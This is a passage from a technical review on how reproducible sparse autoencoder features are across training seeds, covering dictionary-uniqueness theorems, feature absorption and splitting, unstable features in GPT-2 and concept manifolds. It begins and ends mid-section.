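The mean decoder cosine at 5 million tokens was 0.45, so a researcher could describe the same two SAEs as 67%, 45% or 2% similar. The strict figure of 2% is the most informative here. In one pair of features where the assignments agreed but the alignment was only moderate, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

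These SAEs may not have had independent starting weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the seeds differed. SAEs with different seeds might therefore agree even less.

Lim and colleagues varied the seed. With 64 active features per token, the share of features that recurred in both other runs was about 64% after 1 billion tokens, far higher than after 50 million. With 256 active features, it stayed near zero throughout, so more training does not always help. The SAE's design also matters. *Aligned Training* (2026) links each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which made dictionaries from different seeds more similar for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

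*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction loss, because the loss is a poor indicator of how much of a dictionary recurs across training seeds.

### Which features recur

Features that fire often tend to recur more than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia, the mean cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for those that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times. Paulo and Belrose found the same broad pattern, but with many exceptions, including features that fired often yet had no counterpart in any other run.

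Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency separates stable features from unstable ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Frequency alone scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. A feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbor crowding, scored 0.82. Six statistics from a single training run scored 0.87 when combined.

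They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to rotate its features. Crowded features might also be more likely to match by chance, so they repeated the test against a randomly rotated dictionary. In this control, they labelled the closest matches as stable, and crowding predicted the labels no better than chance.

A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked nearly as well on Pythia-160m as one fitted on that model's own labels (0.846 against 0.852). It scored 0.77 on GPT-2 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model. This could help a researcher who can train only one SAE decide which features to trust, but fitting the predictor still requires SAEs trained with several seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses many more runs to directly estimate each feature's probability of reappearing.

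## When a sparse dictionary is unique and when it is not

When two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features, several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, or training may have missed the best one. Measuring how much features vary across seeds cannot distinguish these explanations. Theorems about sparse coding help because they give conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data.

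### Lines and filled planes

Sparsity can determine a rotation that variance leaves undetermined if the data lie on a few lines. Suppose each activation is a multiple of one of m directions, no two of which are parallel. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives a short proof that one activation from each line then determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. Any other dictionary of m entries that rebuilds these activations with one active entry each must have an entry along every line. Two lines cannot share an entry, because they would then be parallel, so the m entries match the m lines one to one.

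For example, let dictionary A contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. Let dictionary B contain the same directions rotated by about 37 degrees, which are (0.8, 0.6), (−0.6, 0.8) and their negatives. Each activation must be rebuilt from a single entry with a positive coefficient. If the only activations are the four points of A, then A fits them clearly better than B. A rebuilds all four exactly, while B rebuilds (1, 0) as 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48), a squared error of 0.36, and has the same error on each of the other three.

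Now spread the activations evenly around the unit circle.

| Activation | Squared error with A | Squared error with B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.36 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average over the circle | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A has lower error than B at some points and higher error at others, but both average exactly 1/2 − 1/π, as does every other rotation of the four directions. They all use one active entry per activation, so neither error nor sparsity can distinguish them, even with more data.

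When activations combine several features at once, the data fill planes or larger subspaces, and their intersections reveal the features. Suppose three features point along the axes of a room and each activation combines two of them, with coefficients of either sign. The data then fill the floor and two walls. The floor meets one wall along the first axis and the other along the second, and the walls meet along the third, so each axis can be recovered. If the first two features always occur together and never with the third, the data fill only the floor, and any two non-parallel directions in the floor reconstruct the data equally well.

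### The classical conditions

The *spark condition* applies to a dictionary that is already known. It requires that no two codes with at most k active entries give exactly the same activation, so any 2k dictionary directions must be linearly independent. The three directions in the earlier SAE example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because the activation (1.2, 1.6) has two exact codes. The condition is easy to meet in high dimensions, where randomly chosen directions satisfy it almost surely as long as 2k is no more than the number of dimensions.

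Near-ties matter more in practice, because SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly. One safeguard is low *coherence* (μ), the largest absolute cosine between any two entries. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a code with k active entries is unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This condition rules out dictionaries with near-duplicate entries, but it is too strict to cover a typical SAE. For 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions, μ cannot be lower than about 0.033, so even with the best possible arrangement of entries, the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 15 active features, while SAEs of that size often use 40.

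The *restricted isometry property* looks at groups of entries instead of pairs. For a dictionary D, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. If this holds with δ < 1 for all z with up to 2k active entries, two very different k-sparse codes cannot produce nearly the same activation. For two entries with a cosine of 0.9, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by a squared length of 2, but their activations differ by only 0.2, so δ is at least 0.9. A small reconstruction error could then hide a large change in the code. The property is practically impossible to check in full. With 4,096 entries and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80.

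Identifying the dictionary as well as the codes also requires data in which features appear in enough different combinations. Hillar and Sommer prove that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k active features are enough. With 10 features and k = 2, that is 3 samples for each of 45 pairs, or 135. With 4,096 features and k = 40, it is about 10⁹⁸ samples. This many samples are not known to be necessary.

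Random data can need far fewer samples. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with as many entries as dimensions, n, and features that are active at random. They proved that a number of samples proportional to n log n almost certainly determines the dictionary. They treated each feature's coefficients across all the samples as a row. If two features are each active on 1% of samples, nearly every mixture of their rows is nonzero on about 2%, so the true rows are the sparsest that can be built by combining the data's rows. This argument doesn't carry over directly to SAEs, because with more features than dimensions, the true rows are generally not combinations of the data's rows.

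Even when the dictionary is unique, an algorithm may not be able to find it. Spielman and colleagues' efficient algorithm is guaranteed to recover it only if each sample has at most about √n active features and the number of samples is of order n² log² n. For n = 768, ignoring constants, that is 26 million samples, compared with about 5,100 for uniqueness.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that recovering the true features is an SAE's unique optimum if the SAE has exactly as many entries as there are features, almost every activation uses a single feature, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. The last condition limits the number of features, because an n-dimensional space can contain at most 2n such directions. In 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536, and researchers usually train much larger dictionaries.

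### A stable dictionary can leave the codes open

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability as agreement between training runs, so it can be measured without knowing any true features. Train two SAEs independently on unlimited data from the same source, and let f₁ and f₂ be their encoders and D₁ and D₂ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if a single matrix Π, which reorders features and may flip their signs, gives

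‖f₁(x) − Πf₂(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation x, and ‖D₁ − D₂Π'‖ ≤ ε_D.

The definition sets no upper limit on ε_z and ε_D, so it is informative only when they are small. Two runs could satisfy it even if the network never uses the features they find.

The definition covers codes as well as dictionaries because matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this by building a dictionary whose entries all lie in one k-dimensional subspace. For k = 2, it could contain (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 3) is the sum of 3 times each of the first two entries, or of about 2.24 times each of the last two. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two active features, but they share none. Two encoders could therefore use this same dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet assign different features to every activation.

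This is an extreme case. A dictionary confined to k dimensions would reconstruct real activations very badly, and the theorem allows any continuous encoder, including ones an SAE's single linear layer could not implement. The result shows that dictionary stability isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that real SAEs fail in this way.

#### The positive theorem

To rule out such dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues require the isometry property to hold only for the combined active features of any two observed activations. If two SAEs both meet this condition with δ < 1 and three further assumptions hold, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same.

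- For every feature, some two activations have that feature in common and no other.
- For each set of features that occurs together, the coefficients vary freely enough to fill a region of k dimensions, not just a line or a surface within it.
- Activations have bounded length, and the reconstruction error is small on all of them.

The proof resembles the room example. When several varied activations all use one set of features in the first SAE and one set in the second, low reconstruction error forces the two sets to span nearly the same subspace. If two sets in the first SAE share only feature i, their counterparts in the second must also share exactly one feature, which is i's partner. The remaining mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

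While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that their original second assumption was too weak. It guaranteed varied activations with the same active features in the first SAE, but those activations could have been spread over many different sets of active features in the second. The current version requires variation throughout a region, which ensures that enough varied activations share a set of active features in the second SAE.

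Even in the most favourable case, where the entries are perfectly orthogonal, the proof requires the error on every activation to be below about 1/(24√k) of the activations' maximum length. For k = 40 that is 0.7%, whereas a typical TopK SAE in the paper's language-model experiments has an error of about 41%. The theorem therefore explains which properties favour agreement, but it guarantees nothing about these SAEs.

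### Agreement of dictionaries and codes in practice

Nelson and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE with several seeds each, always with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time.

- TopK is the standard design, with non-negative codes.
- AbsTopK keeps the 40 largest coefficients in absolute value, so a feature can be active in either direction.
- iSAE adds a training penalty that pushes co-active features towards right angles.
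- iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoding step with five, which lets the encoder correct its first guess.

They used synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, synthetic data built from clustered directions, and real activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. They matched features across seeds with the Hungarian algorithm and reported the mean absolute cosine. Then, for each input, they measured the overlap between the two runs' sets of active features, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

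| SAE | Synthetic, random directions: error | Cosine | Overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Cosine | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On Pythia, the TopK dictionaries matched at 0.813, close to the 0.82 that Song and colleagues found for the same network. But the overlap of 0.398 means that two runs typically agreed on only about 23 of the 40 active features. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of 40 would share about 0.4 features on average. Still, if someone explained a particular output by listing the features active on it, a second run would replace nearly half the list.

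Allowing negative coefficients made the biggest difference. On the synthetic data, this is partly because the true coefficients were both positive and negative, so a non-negative SAE would have needed two opposite entries per direction but had only enough entries for one. Real SAEs also form opposite pairs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why in the case of a single varying quantity. If the quantity is away from its minimum more than half the time, the best non-negative code splits it into two entries pointing in opposite directions.

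With the SAE's own encoder, the isometry penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.526 but raised it on DINOv2 from 0.524 to 0.585. To separate the dictionary's effect from the encoder's, Nelson and colleagues also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks dictionary entries one at a time and refits the coefficients after each choice. With this algorithm, the penalty raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472, so the penalised dictionaries seem to determine codes better.

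That penalty limits only the average deviation from right angles over groups of about 80 features. The average can be low even when one combination of features nearly cancels out, so the measured values don't confirm that the theorem's condition holds.

The most expressive encoder, iSAE-ME, was almost perfect on the synthetic data with random directions, even though its typical error was about 3% of an activation's length. This suggests that the theorem's 0.7% limit is much stricter than necessary. On both real networks, iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs but the least stable dictionaries and codes, so a researcher who chose by reconstruction error alone would have picked the least reproducible SAE.

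Greater stability did not make the features better at detecting known concepts either. In a test on Pythia that predicted labelled concepts from a few features, all four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

### How the size of the dictionary changes the answer

Even if every random seed gave the same features, an SAE of a different size could give different ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can represent every object with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have an entry for each combination, so each object needs only one active feature.

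An L1 penalty on the sum of the coefficients is lower with the larger dictionary. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square at (1, 1) has a penalty of 2. Adding an entry along (1, 1)/√2 reduces the penalty to 1.41, and the reconstruction is still exact. Dorrell generalizes this example. Whenever an activation uses two entries, a new entry pointing straight at it would lower the penalty, so an optimal dictionary that is wide enough has a separate entry for every direction in which the data lie, rather than entries only for the parts that combine to form the data.

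#### Splitting

*Feature splitting* occurs when a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Splitting need not do much harm to interpretation if the parts are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", which together cover the broader category.

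#### Absorption

*Absorption* is harder to notice. A feature seems to represent a general concept but fails to fire on some examples of it, because a more specific feature fires instead.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four true features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four entries. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, fire only when another feature, active on 25%, also fired. The SAE's entry for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present, and the entry for the narrower feature pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

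Both dictionaries can reconstruct the data exactly, but on 5% of inputs the true one needs two active entries and the absorbed one needs only one. The sparsity rule therefore selects the wrong dictionary. Every seed could produce it, so recurrence across seeds would not reveal the mistake.

The same thing happened in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction, switching that feature off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in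 every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Dorrell derives a general rule for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty, non-negative codes and an encoder that always finds the best code. The rule is that no feature in an optimal dictionary fires only when another one does. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore cannot both appear as ordinary nested features, whatever the angle between their directions. In an SAE for GPT-2, none of about 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active features violated the rule on text like the training data, but some did on French, German and computer code. The absence of nested features in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts.

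An SAE with nested features would also break the first of the three assumptions that Nelson and colleagues add to the isometry condition. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" fires, any two activations that share "labrador" also share "dog".

#### No canonical size

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they call stitching. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there. For GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features of the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, and adding such features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete and not just coarser.

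One way to test whether an SAE's features are atomic is to train a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the first one's decoder directions. In one experiment, a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries used about four of them to represent each decoder direction of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as "scientists", "famous people" and "German". Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

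The decomposition explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the supposed components of a typical feature leave out a large part of it. Like any SAE, the meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse combinations, so we can't be more confident that its parts are fundamental than that the features it splits are. The safest conclusion is that features of large SAEs are often approximate combinations of features that smaller SAEs learn. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

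### Three causes of disagreement

Dictionaries can differ from each other, or from the true features, for three reasons. If the true dictionary is known, as in synthetic data, we can distinguish these reasons by comparing the value of the training objective (reconstruction error plus any sparsity penalty) for the true and learned dictionaries.

| Cause | The true dictionary's objective is | Example |
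|---|---|---|
| Several equally good optima | The same | Activations spread evenly around a circle |
| Failed optimisation | Better | One entry covers two features while another is dead |
| An assumption that the data violate | Worse | A narrow feature absorbs a broad one |

Different dictionaries can be equally good optima even when the data come from a true sparse dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE with more entries than there are true features can reach almost zero error without recovering any of them. The analysis counts only reconstruction error and leaves sparsity to the activation function. With TopK and K = 1, an SAE could exactly reconstruct an input containing a single feature only if it had an entry along that feature. These equally good solutions therefore require a sparsity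 rule that lets several entries combine to reconstruct a feature, and a stricter rule would eliminate some of the solutions.

Tang and colleagues also give a small example of failed optimisation. Two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), occur one at a time, and the SAE has two entries with K = 1. Suppose the first entry fires with strength 1 on both features and has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), while the second never fires. Each feature then has a squared error of 0.5, for a total of 1, although a total of 0 is possible. Adjusting the first entry can't help, since one direction can account for only one of the two dimensions. The second entry could fix the problem, but it receives no gradient because it never fires. Resetting dead entries allows training to escape this state. When they did this in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss fell.

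The choice of SAE can matter even when the data meet every assumption. In a test on synthetic data with 1,000 true features, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, while a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, trained on the same data with a dictionary of the same size, recovered none. The ReLU SAE's average best-match similarity was 0.205, barely above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions.

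Dorrell proves that with enough dictionary entries, one can rewrite the idealised problem to have no inferior local optima. That takes about N²/2 entries for N activations, or 500 billion for a million tokens. A dictionary that wide would avoid failed optimisation, but it would also split features as finely as possible.

Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations, but it still helps to compare the runs' objective values on the same held-out data. If one run scores clearly better, the other has not found the best solution. If the scores are equal, the two dictionaries may be tied for best, or both runs may have stopped at equally poor solutions.

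Nelson and colleagues think that optimisation accounts for most of the remaining disagreement on real activations, because their most expressive encoder reconstructed best but agreed least. This is plausible, but a more flexible encoder might also have more solutions that are nearly equally good. The real activations may also contribute to the disagreement, since the same encoder and training method found almost exactly the right dictionary when the data were sparse combinations of 4,096 directions. Some of the structure in real activations may not be a sparse sum of fixed directions. For instance, when a concept varies smoothly along a curve, the positions of an SAE's entries are as unconstrained as they are for the evenly filled circle.

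## Telling a rotated basis from noise in unstable features

When a feature fails to reappear in a second SAE, the new dictionary may not capture its direction at all, or it may cover the same subspace with other axes. Suppose one run learns the direction (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3 and another learns (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The best cosine between the first run's feature and any of the second's is 0.58, below the usual threshold of 0.7, but the second run's three features combined rebuild it exactly. If the first run had learned (0, 0, 0, 1) instead, those three features could not rebuild any of it.

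Checking whether features from the second dictionary span the direction is informative only for a group of features that covers a small part of the space. The whole dictionary has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so it normally spans the entire space and can rebuild any direction, including a random one.

### Ninety-six runs of the same SAE

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share estimates the feature's reappearance probability.

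The mean was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable feature has at least 91 matches and an unstable one has at most 4. In their comparison of SAE types, 52% of this SAE's features were stable and 10% were unstable. Another of their tables lists 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size.

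Identifying the unstable group takes many runs, because a feature with a 50% chance of recurring in each run would be absent from both of two other runs a quarter of the time, but would almost never be absent from 91 of 95.

### What the unstable features contribute

Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The explained variance of the reconstruction fell only slightly without the unstable features and much more without the stable ones. When they put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2, its next-token loss likewise rose only slightly without the unstable features and much more without the stable ones.

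A language model also wrote a description of each feature. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responded to "wr" at the start of words, and one stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 classified 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

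These results don't distinguish a rotated basis from noise. Noise would contribute little to reconstruction, but so would real features for rare word fragments.

### How much of the space the unstable features cover

The evidence for a rotated basis is geometric. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured the effective rank of each group's decoder directions. They scaled the singular values to sum to 1 and took the exponential of their entropy. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.6.

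In groups of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 times the dimension of the space, compared with 0.80 to 0.81 for stable features. The unstable features therefore occupy fewer dimensions, but still about 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional space. In that space, 768 random directions would have an effective rank of about 0.81 times the dimension.

They then tested whether different runs share this subspace. Let the columns of X_s be the unstable decoder directions of run s, and let P_a project onto the r leading singular directions of run a's unstable features. The cross-run score is

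‖P_a X_s‖² / ‖X_s‖²,

the share of the squared length of run s's unstable features that run a's subspace captures. Averaged over pairs of runs, this score was close to the score that run s achieved with its own r leading directions. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs mostly mix the same subspace in different ways.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures on average r/d of any set of directions, which is 65% at r = 500 and d = 768. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, notes that random subspaces of dimensions k and l in an n-dimensional space share k + l − n dimensions when that number is positive, and derives the distribution of the remaining principal angles. For two random subspaces of equal rank in 768 dimensions, these results give the following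 values.

| Rank of each subspace | Mean squared cosine of the principal angles | Dimensions they must share | Smallest nonzero angle, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 77° |
| 77 | 0.10 | 0 | 53° |
| 384 | 0.50 | 0 | Near 0° |
| 500 | 0.65 | 232 | 18° |
| 620 | 0.81 | 472 | 38° |

Two unrelated subspaces of rank 500 would therefore have 232 principal angles of exactly zero, so a researcher who reported only the smallest angles would find perfect agreement.

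For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the cross-run score with the within-run score, and used a random baseline only in a synthetic experiment. Their GPT-2 comparison still rules out the simplest kind of noise, in which each run's roughly 1,600 unstable features point in independent random directions. In that case, a run's own best 384-dimensional subspace would capture about 78% of the features' squared length, and another run's would capture only 50%. The two scores they report agree too closely to fit that gap.

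Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on a different run. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cut-off for instability. If 10% of features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would score only 0.18. The unstable features clearly lie in a similar region in each run, but they could still be noise, because the classifier would also transfer if each run scattered features at random over that region.

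Neuroscientists have a stricter null for this problem. They often divide the cross-condition score by the within-condition score to get an alignment index, which runs from 0 to 1. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* warns that the index is trivially 1 when the subspaces fill the whole space. As a baseline, *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* drew 10,000 random subspaces using the covariance of the recorded neurons, which made high-variance directions more likely to appear. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* did the same with 1,000 ten-dimensional subspaces. Both papers looked for unusually low overlap, whereas a test of recurrence would look for unusually high overlap.

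Chance overlap is much less of a problem for low-rank subspaces, but exceeding it is also weaker evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared four-dimensional subspaces in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where the mean squared cosine expected by chance is 0.0008. Subspaces for persona differences overlapped at 0.51 across four domains, including medicine and code, or about 657 times chance. But subspaces for style overlapped at 0.80 and those for topic at 0.46, so an overlap hundreds of times greater than chance may be ordinary for that model.

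### A synthetic plane

To check that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight of these directions.

TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions less well. But the subspaces the SAEs learned for them were more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

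The result looks messier than a pure rotation. If each SAE had 20 entries in the plane at random angles, a feature would have a match by chance 99.7% of the time. The recurrence rate of about 25% suggests that few entries lay cleanly in the plane and that others mixed directions in the plane with generic ones.

The data also contained more information about the individual features than the SAEs recovered. If exactly one unstable feature fires on an input and the SAE has the generic features right, subtracting the generic features' contribution from the activation leaves the unstable feature's true direction in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues clustered these remainders, and the cluster centres matched the 20 true directions much better than the SAE's own features did. The clustering required knowing the number of true features. Explained variance also did not improve when they put the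 centres into the SAE and retrained its encoder.

Unstable axes in a shared subspace therefore don't show that the data have no natural axes there. In this example, the data had natural axes that the SAE left undetermined. Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic model as evidence that the mechanism is sufficient to cause instability, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real network. They also note that which features count as stable or unstable depends on both the cosine threshold and the probability cut-off.

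### How the unstable share changes with the method

If instability came only from GPT-2's activations, changing the SAE's sparsity rule should make little difference. It makes a large one.

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
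| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity limits. The L1 penalty may stabilise features by favouring particular axes within a subspace where TopK does not determine the axes. But the L1-trained SAE also reconstructs less well, so it may instead omit some of what TopK's unstable features represent. The comparison between JumpReLU and TopK is easier to interpret because the last two SAEs in the table reconstruct equally well. JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable features, although it uses more active features per token.

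With longer training, the unstable share of the TopK SAE's features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues explains why more data may not help. An SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that training approaches the best solution and only one set of features achieves it. If several sets are equally good, extra tokens don't make any of them better than the others. The share would also level off if training kept getting stuck in different poor solutions, so the plateau doesn't identify the cause.

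The share of unstable features also varies across models, layers and dictionary sizes, so the 8% does not apply generally. With 16,384 features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 21.9% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. On layer 7 of Pythia-160m, the share rose from 6.2% to 46.8% when they made the dictionary four times larger.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

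#### Pooling features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues used the recurring features to build a more stable SAE. They pooled the dictionaries of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After about 2 million tokens of further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the features least likely to reappear did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same number of tokens.

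Further training also pushed some of the pooled features towards directions that rarely recur. In the example shown, every selected feature began with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, and some then fell below that. Since training reduces reconstruction error, these less stable directions are probably useful. This is some evidence against treating them as noise, and it complicates the recommendation in the conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* to use stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". Such a filter could discard a subspace needed in every run, because no two runs divide it the same way.

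### Concepts on curved surfaces

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why SAEs learn different axes. Many concepts vary continuously, and their activations lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold. The researchers distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold.

- In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the manifold's subspace and is active everywhere on it.
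- In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold and rarely fires with the others.
- In dilution, many overlapping features fire in changing combinations.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many arrangements of features can represent the same manifold equally well, so different seeds may produce different but equally valid features.

A circle is the simplest example. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points around a circle. The features divided the circle into arcs, and adding features kept lowering the loss slightly. Because the points fill the circle evenly, nothing in the data determines where the arcs begin.

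However, this freedom would not produce unstable features by Gerasimov and colleagues' definition. If two runs each place eight evenly spaced features around a circle, the worst offset is 22.5 degrees, so every feature has a match with a cosine of at least 0.92. Even with four features per run, the worst cosine is 0.707, which just passes the threshold. Rotation alone makes matches rare only in larger subspaces. If two runs each placed 12 random directions in the same 12-dimensional subspace, a feature would have a match about 5% of the time. A low-dimensional curve could still contribute to instability if its features also respond to unrelated content, which Bhalla and colleagues report is common.

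In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that SAEs divide manifolds among many features. They trained five types of SAE at layer 19 and, for each known manifold, selected the features that explained most of its variance. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features well beyond the number needed to span the manifold, which they interpret as dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, some features responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

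The evidence for the claim about instability is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE and found little agreement between their decoder directions, but strong agreement between their feature activations on inputs from a single manifold. These comparisons varied the architecture, not just the seed. Some agreement is also unavoidable, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a circle well must preserve it, whatever features they use.

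Other findings count against curved concepts as the main cause.

- The unstable features in GPT-2 mostly respond to word fragments, which have no obvious continuous order.
- SAE features for the days of the week tend to respond to individual days. Seven separate clusters of activations would give every run the same seven places to put features.
- Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stopped dividing toy manifolds into ever finer pieces when the points also varied in distance from the centre. They do not know whether real manifolds resemble the toy ones that SAEs divide or the ones that they don't.

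Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recur more often than isolated ones, which also fits poorly with a simple rotation. In their SAEs, the median correlation between matched features' activations was highest in the most crowded tenth of features, at 0.95, and was 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. But this comparison covers only matched features, so rotation could still explain an unstable minority.

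### Testing a group of unstable features

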